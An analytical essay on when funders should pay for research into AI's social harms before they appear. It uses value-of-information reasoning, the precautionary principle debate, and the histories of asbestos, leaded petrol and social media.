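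The work of administering grants helped persuade Anthropic to give up small ones, which do take more administration per dollar. Its $200 million fund would make nearly 6,700 grants of $30,000, each with a contract, payments and a report to read. If each grant takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, administration adds $4,000, which is 13% of a $30,000 grant but less than 0.1% of a $5 million one. A $5 million trial needs closer supervision than a survey, but not 160 times as much. A company of Anthropic's size could still hire more grant managers, so its $1 million minimum is partly a choice about how its staff should spend their time.

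### Paying partners to make small grants

A large funder can avoid most of this work by giving a partner a lump sum to divide into grants, which is often called regranting. If Anthropic gave a university or a nonprofit $5 million and the partner kept 10% for its costs, the remaining $4.5 million would pay for 150 grants of $30,000, and Anthropic's staff would manage a single contract. The company is open to pilots run by partners, but those would mostly test economic remedies. A partner would need Anthropic's agreement to fund something like interviews with lonely chatbot users.

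Several organisations issued the call for proposals in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, runs it for all of them. The lower tier offers up to $300,000 to applicants anywhere in the world. In the projects it funds, Schmidt Sciences also caps indirect costs, the share of a grant that goes to expenses such as buildings and administration, at 10%. The cap lets the funder's money pay for more research, but a university with higher overheads has to cover the difference from other sources.

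Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 foundations, institutions and research groups in the natural sciences that have joined a programme that gives free credit for using Claude. Credit is simpler to hand out than cash because nobody has to audit how a researcher spent it, but it can't be used to pay a salary or a survey firm.

Manifund, an online funding platform, has a lighter process in which donors give budgets to individuals called regrantors, who decide which projects to support. It planned to distribute about $2 million this way in the programme's first six months. Separately, donations through Manifund paid for about 11 extra places at MATS, which shows that small donors can add places to a programme that has room.

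Regranting shifts the work of reviewing to a partner, who has to be competent. Individual regrantors can decide quickly because they know the field, but for the same reason they are likely to fund people they have already met. A doctoral student in Nairobi or Dhaka who has lost access to Anthropic's small awards may not know any regrantors. An open call run by a partner would be slower and cost more per grant, but it would probably reach that student more reliably.

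### What the researcher would otherwise be doing

A stipend also understates the cost of a place when the researcher gives up other valuable work to take it. AI companies pay some social scientists well. Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months (Crawford, 2026, *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*). Its fellows have a PhD or similar experience in economics, law, policy, philosophy or cognitive science, and they test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own subjects. An economist who qualified for both this fellowship and the one on AI's economic effects would give up between $33,000 and $100,000 by choosing the latter. The two programmes recruit somewhat different people, since the lower-paying one does not require a PhD, but a funder that hopes to attract experienced scholars has to compete with the higher figure.

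A funder may lose more from the work a fellow gives up than from the stipend. If a fellow would otherwise have spent four months on alignment, a funder worried about catastrophe loses that research, but the same funder loses almost nothing if the fellow is a sociologist who would otherwise have studied something unrelated to AI. The CAIS fellowship kept this loss small by running from June to August, when most professors aren't teaching, and by accepting scholars who had never worked on AI. Mentors also give up research time, and the studies that Anthropic's economists would do if they weren't supervising may well be better than the fellows'.

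The marginal cost of a grant can therefore fairly be called low when the recipient already has a salary and a source of data, and a funder has already reviewed the proposal. For that person, $10,000 to $70,000 may be nearly the whole cost. This is less true of the first few places in a new programme, which must also pay for an office and a manager, or of a residency that depends on a company's private data and the attention of its senior staff. It is also less true of a hundred more places than of one. A hundred extra fellows on Anthropic's terms would cost about $12.7 million in stipends and computing, which any of the largest funders could afford, but they would need 50 mentors if each mentor took two fellows.

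## When is it worth paying for research before harm appears?

Research on a possible harm is worth paying for when its results could change what somebody does and that change would save more than the combined cost of the research and any needless precautions. A study that nobody would act on isn't worth funding, however severe the harm. This includes a study whose warnings are wrong so often that a sensible official would ignore them.

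The simplest version of the cost argument multiplies three numbers. Let p be the chance that a study finds a harm that somebody could still avoid, a the chance that somebody acts on the finding, and L the loss that the action would avoid. A study costing C pays for itself when

p × a × L > C

One four-month place at Anthropic costs about $127,000 for the stipend and computing. If the research could prevent a loss of $1 billion, it breaks even when the combined chance of finding the harm and of somebody acting on the finding, p × a, is about 1 in 7,900. If a funder gives the study a 1% chance of finding such a harm and thinks somebody would act on one such finding in ten, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. The expected saving is then $1 million, nearly eight times the cost.

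This result does little to help a funder choose, because almost any study would pass. Few people could honestly put a competent researcher's chances below 1 in 7,900 on a subject that affects hundreds of millions of users. A study of AI and loneliness passes, and so does a study of AI and handwriting if the funder assumes a large enough loss from bad handwriting. Most rival uses of the money pass too. A funder with $10 million can pay for 78 of these places and has to choose between them and everything else it could fund. That requires distinguishing a combined chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, a tenfold difference in value, and nobody has the data to do so.

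The formula also leaves out the cost of acting on a finding and the possibility that the finding is mistaken. It counts a precaution as a benefit of the study that recommended it, even if people would have taken that precaution anyway.

### What a study is worth to a decision

Economists deal with gaps in knowledge by calculating the value of information, which is how much a study would improve the expected outcome of a decision. They work out the best choice given what is known now and the best choice after each possible result of the study, then compare the expected outcomes. A study has zero value by this measure if none of its possible results would change the choice.

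Health economists use value of information analysis to decide which medical research to fund. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, recommend it to funders who now set priorities mostly by consensus among experts and other interested parties, a process that tends to be opaque and may give special interests too much influence. According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, the method also suits problems outside medicine, as long as an analyst can state them as decisions under uncertainty.

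Suppose a company is about to give an AI tutor to a large number of schoolchildren. The tutor has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm. A safeguard, such as regular checks by a human teacher, costs 20 units and prevents the harm completely.

Without a study, the company should do nothing, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100), while the safeguard costs 20 for certain.

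With perfect knowledge, the company would pay for the safeguard only in the 10% of cases where the harm is real. Its expected loss would fall from 10 to 2 (10% of the safeguard's cost of 20), so perfect knowledge is worth 8. This figure is called the expected value of perfect information, and it is an upper limit on what anyone should spend on research. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, describes it as the most a healthcare system would pay for more evidence about a decision.

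Real studies make mistakes. Suppose this one detects 70% of real harms and raises a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases. The possible results are:

| | Harm is real | No harm | Total | Chance of harm, given this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7% | 18% | 25% | 28% |
| No warning | 3% | 72% | 75% | 4% |

After a warning, doing nothing has an expected loss of 28, so the company should pay 20 for the safeguard. With no warning, the expected loss is 4, so the company should do nothing. The company pays for the safeguard 25% of the time and suffers an undetected harm 3% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the safeguard costs 5 and the harm costs 3. The total is 8, compared with 10 without the study, so the study is worth 2.

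The company in this example is right to act on the study's warnings, even though nearly three quarters of them are false, because a safeguard costs much less than the harm it would prevent. The simple formula would have valued the study at 7 (the 7% of cases in which it catches a real harm, times 100). That is 5 too high because it leaves out spending on safeguards, 3.6 of which goes on safeguards against harms that don't exist.

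If the company acts on only half of the warnings, the study's value drops from 2 to 1. If the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 40%, the value drops to zero. Warnings then arrive 43% of the time, and only 16% of them are true, so the expected loss after a warning is about 16. The safeguard costs 20, so the company should do nothing whatever the study finds. The study stops being useful once the false-alarm rate reaches about 31%. Above that rate, a company that paid for the safeguard after every warning would lose more than it would have with no study. At the 40% rate, it would lose 11.6 on average.

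The value also depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand. With the original study (70% detection, 20% false alarms), the figures are:

| Chance of harm before the study | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 8 | 2 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 8 |
| 30% | Safeguard | 14 | 4 |
| 40% | Safeguard | 12 | 0 |

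The study is most valuable when the decision to pay for the safeguard is close. If the estimated chance of harm is 5% before the study, even a warning leaves the harm too unlikely to justify the safeguard. If the estimate is 40%, even a reassuring result leaves the harm too likely to ignore, so the company should pay for the safeguard without waiting for research. Advocates who call a harm nearly certain are therefore arguing for action, which weakens the case for studying whether the harm exists. They might still want research on which safeguard works.

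When real harms are rare, reducing a study's false alarms can add more value than improving its detection rate. Starting from a 10% chance of harm, cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10% adds 1.8 to the study's value. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 80% adds only 0.8, because harmless cases are nine times as common as harmful ones. This favours paying for an experiment that can test a suspected harm, such as Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up chatbots, over paying for another search for possible harms.

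In medicine, the probabilities come largely from trials. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of interventions to treat or prevent neuropathic ulcers*, a study of a treatment for ulcers caused by leprosy, ran its model across the plausible range of every uncertain figure and calculated the value of removing all the uncertainty, per 1,000 patients. Nobody can yet do this credibly for an AI tutor. The 10%, 70% and 20% above are made up, and a funder's own figures would be guesses.

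Guesses are still useful if the funder varies them, as the table does, and sees where the answer changes. Analysts can also decide what to study by working out the value of learning a single unknown, such as the cost of the safeguard. That value sometimes exceeds the value of learning about the harm itself. If checks by teachers turned out to cost 5 instead of 20, the company should adopt them immediately, since 5 is less than the expected loss of 10. A small study of what checking costs might settle whether to adopt the checks faster than a long study of the tutor's effects on children.

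### When a decision cannot be undone

Early research has extra value when a decision is hard to reverse. The classic paper on this, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A developer who leaves the land alone can still build on it later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been built on. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has a value, called quasi-option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even if nobody dislikes risk, as long as information may arrive and one of the choices would make it useless.

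Suppose a government could replace its training scheme for junior court translators with AI. There is a 70% chance that this brings a gain of 30, and a 30% chance that it causes a loss of 50 because in ten years the courts have no senior translators to check the machines. The expected gain from going ahead now is 6 (21 minus 15). Suppose the government would lose 5 by waiting a year, but could learn in that time which case it is in. It would then go ahead only in the good case, for an expected gain of 16 (21 minus 5). Waiting is much better, but only if somebody does the research, because a year's delay in which nobody learned anything would leave an expected gain of only 1 (6 minus 5).

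If the government could instead reopen the scheme easily, so that a bad first year would cost 5 rather than 50, it should start at once and study the effects as they appear, for an expected gain of 19.5. The easier a change is to reverse, the less reason there is to delay it for research. A chatbot's tendency to flatter its users is fairly easy to reverse because the company can retrain the model, although retraining can't undo the decisions users made in the meantime. The disappearance of a profession's junior posts is hard to reverse.

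According to the OECD, this kind of value exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that it cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, so a funder should not add the two together. The paper also shows that some of the conclusions need changing when the choice is one of degree, as it is with most AI products. For example, a government could use AI translation in one court in twenty, and might learn more from that than from a year of waiting.

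Research alone cannot keep an option open. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that only researched climate change and left emissions cuts for later, as some people wanted, would lose options while it studied them. Similarly, if the government closes the translators' training scheme and commissions a study in the same month, the trainers will have left by the time the study appears, however good it is.

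The LessWrong post *Societal impacts research has no timeline* asks for research alongside development rather than before it. Such research can guide changes that are still possible, such as retraining a model. When a change is hard to undo, somebody also has to pay to keep the old arrangement going. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators buy this sort of "option" when a harm is irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is. Keeping a few translators in training would be an example, and would probably cost far more than the study. Buying such options is also one answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and hard to change later.

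The word "irreversible" is easy to overuse because, as Sunstein points out, every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. If a useful AI tutor arrives a year late, the children who left school that year never get to use it. A supporter of early research therefore has to argue that the harm would be much harder to put right than the losses caused by delay.

### Time, repetition and other researchers

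Several ordinary considerations reduce a study's value further, and supporters of early research rarely count them.

The first is time. Economists discount future losses, counting a later loss as smaller than the same loss today. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, a British study of care during surgery, used a discount rate of 3.5% a year to value further evidence. At that rate, a loss of $1 billion in ten years counts as about $709 million now, and one in thirty years as about $356 million. Discounting changes the result of the simple formula very little, because a study that needs a 1 in 7,900 chance without discounting would need about 1 in 2,800 even for the thirty-year loss.

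The fuller calculation is more sensitive to discounting. In the AI tutor example, if the harm of 100 would arrive in ten years but the company has to pay for the safeguard today, discounting reduces the harm to 71. The expected loss after a warning is then 28% of 71, or just under 20. The safeguard still costs 20, so it is no longer worth acting on a warning, and the study is worth nothing. Many people reject discounting when the losses fall on children or later generations, and a funder who rejects it would get the original answer of 2.

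How long a finding stays true may matter more than the discount rate. The surgery researchers assumed that patients would benefit from the evidence for five years. At a 3.5% discount rate, a finding that saves $1 million a year for five years is worth about $4.5 million today, while one that goes out of date after a year is worth less than $1 million. Companies replace AI models often, so a finding about one model's quirks may last only months, but a finding about what people lose when they stop asking each other for help could outlast many models.

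Repeating a study brings diminishing returns. If the company commissions a second, independent study of the tutor that is equally accurate, the value of its evidence rises from 2 to 3.2. A third study raises it to 4.4, but a fourth adds only 0.3, and no amount of research can raise the total above 8. With two studies, the company should pay for the safeguard only if both give a warning, so it can save money by buying the second study only if the first gives one. It would make the same decisions but buy the second study only a quarter of the time. A funder who announces twenty fellowships on one subject at once gives up that saving. The studies also have to be independent to add this much. Two analyses of chatbot logs, for example, would miss the same things.

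The last deduction is for what would have happened without the funding. If there is a 60% chance that another team would have found the same thing in time, the funder can claim only 40% of the value. If the other team would have found it a year later, the funder can claim credit for the harm avoided during that year. This is a reason to prefer subjects that few others study, such as adult loneliness, to labour economics, which now has hundreds of millions of dollars in funding. The adjustment can mislead when a subject lacks researchers because no official or company is interested in the answer, since the chance that somebody acts on a finding is then low as well.

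Together, the deductions greatly lower the estimated return. Suppose the tutor would cause $1 billion of harm, soon enough that discounting doesn't matter. One unit in the example is then $10 million, and the study is worth $20 million. If the company acts on half the warnings, that falls to $10 million. A 60% chance that somebody else would have made the discovery lowers it to $4 million. One fellow is unlikely to produce a study this accurate in four months, so suppose it takes twenty fellows, at a total cost of $2.5 million. The research then returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent. The simple formula, which counts only the 7% chance of catching a real harm, would have put the return at more than $27.

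These inputs are invented, like the earlier ones, and another reader could choose numbers that make the return ten times higher or push it below a dollar. But a funder has much more reason to ask whether something else would do more good when the return is $1.60 than when it is $27.

### What an "incalculable" cost can justify

In the LessWrong post, the "incalculable" cost of repair evidently means a very large loss, since an unknown loss might be small. If it meant an unlimited loss, the argument would justify far too much.

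If L is infinite, every study with an above-zero chance of helping passes the formula at any price. A $127 billion fellowship would be as good a buy as a $127,000 one. The same reasoning can also count against research. A mistaken study might persuade a government to ban an AI tutor that would have educated millions of children with no school to go to, and somebody could call that loss incalculable too. There would then be unlimited reasons both to fund the research and to stop it. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues more generally that rules placing a heavy burden of proof on only one side can lead to extreme conclusions. Tomasik prefers to weigh both sides by expected value, and still thinks this supports a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies.

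"Irreversible" can more sensibly describe losses that money wouldn't replace, such as a person losing the habit of forming their own opinions. Sunstein thinks this is part of what environmentalists mean when they call the loss of a species irreversible. But such goods aren't infinitely valuable. People give up some of them every day for other things they want, and they will pay a definite sum to lower the risk of losing them.

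A call for precaution may also express a wish for insurance. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a choice between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble is slightly cheaper on average, at $19.80, but most people would take the certain loss. A funder who feels the same way about AI can reasonably pay more than the expected saving for research that guards against a disaster. This extra amount is limited, however, and in the example it is 20 cents.

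It would be just as wrong to leave out a harm because nobody can put a number on it. Leaving it out values it at zero, and probably everyone agrees that the harm is greater than zero, even if they disagree about its size.

A funder can avoid most of this difficulty by asking how large the loss would have to be to justify funding the study. With a $127,000 place and a combined chance of 1 in 1,000, it would have to be $127 million, or $12.70 per person if ten million people use the product. A funder may have no idea whether heavy use of a chatbot costs the average user $50 or $5,000 in lost friendships and skills, and still be fairly confident that the loss exceeds $12.70, if it does any harm at all. The post's argument is much stronger in this form because nobody has to calculate the actual loss. The funder still has to estimate the combined chance honestly, including the chance that somebody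 acts on the findings.

### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and regulators have argued about the same problem for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before they have proof of it. Under the weak version, which governments agreed to in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty can't justify putting off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong version, regulators restrict a risky activity until its promoter shows that it is safe enough.

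Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle as close to a truism but rejects the strong version because it gives no guidance. There are risks on every side, and the strong version forbids all of them. Critics more often object that strict precaution costs too much. A country that bans nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal. Long trials of new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good ones from people who are dying. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, it faced a cost of more than $200 million a year, and estimates of lives saved ranged from about 5 to more than 100 a year. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic.

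On this view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because its users ignore some of the risks. People notice losses more than missed gains, fear new dangers more than familiar ones and tend to think of nature as kind. For example, a regulator that banned AI companion chatbots to protect lonely people might think it was being cautious, but the ban would leave some of those people with nobody to talk to.

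In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) argues that the strong principle's primary goal is to avoid mistaking a dangerous product for a safe one, and that it also gives companies a reason to research risks before anyone is harmed. Under the American chemicals law of 1976, the government had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Manufacturers therefore had a reason not to study their chemicals, since any data they produced might be used against them by regulators or in court. After 35 years, basic safety data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce, and the government had restricted only five under the law's main power. (Congress rewrote the law in 2016.) The European Union instead requires companies that make or import ten tons or more of a chemical to submit safety data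 before selling it, under the slogan "No Data, No Market".

Sachs also denies that the strong version leads to paralysis. Every American state bars people from practising medicine until they prove they are qualified, even though this makes doctors scarcer and some patients surely suffer for it. Legislators saw risks on both sides and chose a default. A default can have exceptions, as when negotiators banned the pesticide DDT worldwide but let countries keep using it against malarial mosquitoes. It can also be milder than a ban, such as a warning label or a limit on where a product may be used. In Sachs's view, having to calculate every trade-off before acting itself causes paralysis.

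The AI tutor example shows why the default matters. Suppose the children bear the harm and the company pays only for the safeguard. If the company can launch without the safeguard until somebody proves harm, a perfect study has a 10% chance of making it pay 20 for the safeguard, an average loss of 2. If the company must use the safeguard until it proves the tutor harmless, the same study has a 90% chance of saving it 20. The company would then pay up to 18 for the research, so no foundation would need to fund a fellowship.

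Sunstein's objection still holds when no study can settle the question. If the chance of harm is 10%, society loses 20 for certain under the strong rule to avoid an expected loss of 10. If the chance is 30%, it loses 20 to avoid an expected loss of 30, and the strong rule is better. Sachs partly agrees, conceding that more testing often brings diminishing returns, that some effects of low doses may never become clear, and that a government that reviewed every product would need a great many expert staff. Sachs would therefore reserve the strong rule for serious threats that lawsuits and milder regulation handle badly, especially diffuse harms with complex causes that people haven't agreed to bear. AI's effects on loneliness or opinion are diffuse and complex, but most people who use a chatbot chose to, which counts against treating it like a chemical in the water.

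The two sides differ much less about research than about regulation. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. Most of the worries about AI's effects on people rest on weak evidence, so a fellowship or a small grant is a proportionate response even for someone who thinks the strong principle is senseless. However, fellowships don't change the default. In the example, a foundation that paid for the whole study would save the company the cost of the research, but the company would still expect to lose 2 from an honest answer, and the company might well be the only source of the data.

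## What has late action cost before, and could research have warned in time?

Asbestos may kill up to 400,000 Europeans over a few decades, and leaded petrol lowered the intelligence of a generation of American children. Simple studies that nobody carried out could have given earlier warning of both harms. But governments also delayed for years after good evidence arrived, and more research would not have shortened that delay. Social media is harder to judge, since researchers still disagree about how much it harms young people.

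### Too early to know, too late to change

The Collingridge dilemma, from *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980), is that a technology's effects are hard to know early on and hard to change by the time they are known. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, change becomes hard because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology and groups form with an interest in keeping it.

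Collingridge concluded from the dilemma that it was better to keep technologies changeable than to try to predict their social effects, though the dilemma seems to support paying for research early. He recommended decisions that people could reverse or correct cheaply. Still, people have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, so his advice favours studying a technology in use over predicting its effects before release.

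The equivalent for AI is the "evidence dilemma" described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts helped to write it. According to *The AI evidence dilemma*, a newsletter from the company One Giant Leap, waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough carries its own risks.

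The problem is worse for AI in one respect. In Collingridge's account, people eventually learn what a technology does, even if they learn too late. But findings about an AI model can go out of date within months, so officials can act late and still be badly informed.

### Three late responses

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two collections of case studies on how governments responded to early warnings. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, each case study in the 2001 volume examined when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did. But dates alone don't show whether research would have helped. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, observes that science can be insufficient, but also that people can misinterpret or ignore it. More research can remedy insufficient science,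 but it would prevent only some of the misinterpretation and neglect, if any.

| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | Social media and young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1898 (UK) | 1922 (US) | About 2011 (US) |
| Effective action | 1999 (UK ban) | 1973–76 (US limits) | Perhaps December 2025 (Australia's age limit) |
| Estimated cost | 250,000–400,000 deaths in Europe | 824 million IQ points in the US | No accepted figure |
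| Main obstacles | Weak enforcement, long delay before illness, costs borne by others | Industry control of research, burden of proof on doctors | Disputed evidence, legal protection for platforms |
| Was knowledge missing or ignored? | Missing at first, then ignored | Missing, because nobody paid for it | Partly still missing |

The agency chose most of its cases because they had gone badly, so they show how delay happens but not how often.

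#### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The particles were sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass. A year later, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom in an asbestos factory. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906. That same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile mills.

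Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that nobody checked the man's story or examined the other workers at his factory. Deane had already suggested what kind of death statistics would help. Official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. North American insurers required less evidence, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

A simple study led the British government to introduce legal controls on asbestos dust in 1931. Two government inspectors examined 363 workers and reported in 1930 that about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The figure was 66% among those employed for 20 years or more, and zero among those employed for less than four. The inspectors probably underestimated the harm, because they saw only current workers and missed people who had left through illness. A survey of a chatbot's current users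 would have the same weakness.

This part of the history supports the case for early research. Inspectors could have begun such surveys soon after Deane's report, and once somebody did one, rules followed within about a year. But the authorities brought only two prosecutions under those rules between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who installed and handled asbestos products, whose work was often more dangerous.

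In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers exposed to asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. He published the finding although their company's directors tried to stop him. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that can develop after only months of exposure and usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

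Gee and Greenberg put the cost of the expected asbestos deaths in Europe at €400 billion, valuing each life at €1 million, as transport studies often do. This figure uses the top of the range of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths and excludes the billions that owners will spend removing asbestos from buildings. It also includes any deaths that earlier action would not have prevented, so it doesn't isolate the cost of acting late.

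A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of 52,600 victims and 41 billion of 67 billion guilders (roughly €19 billion of €30 billion). Greenpeace campaigns against such hazards, so the figures may be on the high side. The link with mesothelioma was already well established by 1965. By this estimate, nearly two thirds of the Dutch victims were harmed because existing knowledge was ignored, which research fellowships would not have prevented.

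Several things delayed action on asbestos. Companies made the profits while workers, families, insurers and health services bore most of the costs, which kept asbestos cheap. Cartels also slowed the spread of substitutes. The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so by the time researchers had measured the damage from one period's dust, the factories were cleaner and managers could say the findings were out of date. AI companies can already say the same about any study of last year's model.

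#### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too soon. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". The Surgeon General asked the manufacturers whether they had considered this. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, replied that they had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

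In October 1924, five workers at a plant in New Jersey died within days, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol for the following May, and it lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would spread so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Industry speakers replied that it was essential to progress and that nobody had proved it harmed the public.

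A government committee then studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers in seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money to follow people over many years. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the service never did this research. For the next 40 years, the manufacturers conducted and paid for every study of the additive.

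Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of missing knowledge. Experts had asked for a particular study, and nobody funded it. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, compared men who handled the additive with other men at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and decided that it was natural and harmless. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. An unexposed group might have revealed his mistake, but lead had already spread too widely for him to find one that way.

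The correction came from an outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who kept finding lead contamination in the samples he was using to date the Earth. He traced the lead through ocean fish, ancient remains and Greenland ice, and argued in 1965 that modern people carried hundreds of times as much of it as their pre-industrial ancestors. A modest grant to somebody like Patterson in 1930 might have been among the best investments in the history of public health, but a funder would have had trouble identifying a geochemist as the person to support.

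The Environmental Protection Agency ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol in 1973, and the courts upheld the order in 1976. By 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol had halved and the average American's blood lead had fallen by 37%. But the order came six years before Needleman's best-known study, which used children's milk teeth to link lead with lower IQ. Better science helped, but General Motors also had a commercial reason to want unleaded fuel, because it had announced before the order that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead destroys.

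In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. They estimated childhood blood lead levels from petrol use, then applied the known relationship between blood lead and IQ, so the total depends on both steps. Almost all of this exposure came after the warnings of the 1920s, so nearly all of the loss counts as a result of late action. Alcohol was an available alternative, though a more expensive one. Government engineers had run more than 2,000 tests on alcohol and petrol engines in 1907 and 1908, and Midgley himself had promoted alcohol blends in 1921.

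#### Social media

The first credible warning about social media and young people plausibly came in 2011, when the American Academy of Pediatrics described "Facebook depression" in a report for doctors, though the evidence was thin. In 2013, Kross and colleagues texted 82 people five times a day for two weeks and found that they felt worse after using Facebook more (*Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*).

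Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another from 2004, which created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that already had the site with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Because the survey data ended in 2008, an economist with a one-year grant could have produced much the same result by about 2010, before most teenagers owned a smartphone.

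That study was of college students using an early, simple version of Facebook. The evidence on today's teenagers is mixed. Nagata and colleagues, in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), followed nearly 12,000 American children from age nine or ten. When a child used social media more than usual, depressive symptoms tended to rise the next year, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. But University of Manchester researchers who followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 reported in January 2026 that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression.

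Experiments with adults suggest that social media has a small average effect on emotional state. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.04. Those effects would matter across hundreds of millions of users, but nobody can safely use them to estimate the total effect on teenagers.

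In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies had probably harmed one person, which is possible even if the apps' average effect on users is close to zero. Neither award is an estimate of the cost to society.

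Legislators had few settled findings to act on, and the companies held the best data but published little of it. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs concentrated on how the companies had designed and described their products. Australia went furthest, barring under-16s from holding social media accounts from December 2025. By the following month, platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Researchers are only beginning to find out whether the law makes children happier, though a later parliament can repeal it.

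### How often are early warnings wrong?

Critics of precaution argue that if governments acted on every warning, as a reader of these histories might conclude they should, they would restrict many harmless things. The European Environment Agency asked industry for examples of such false alarms for its 2001 volume, but it received none that it considered suitable and left them out. Its 2013 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, has a chapter on false alarms.

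That chapter draws on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called needless regulation, mostly from a few books by critics of precaution, and checked each against reviews by scientific bodies. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and scientists now had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose it.

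Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list how they classified all 88:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
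| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because of a crop disease that turned out to be mild. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

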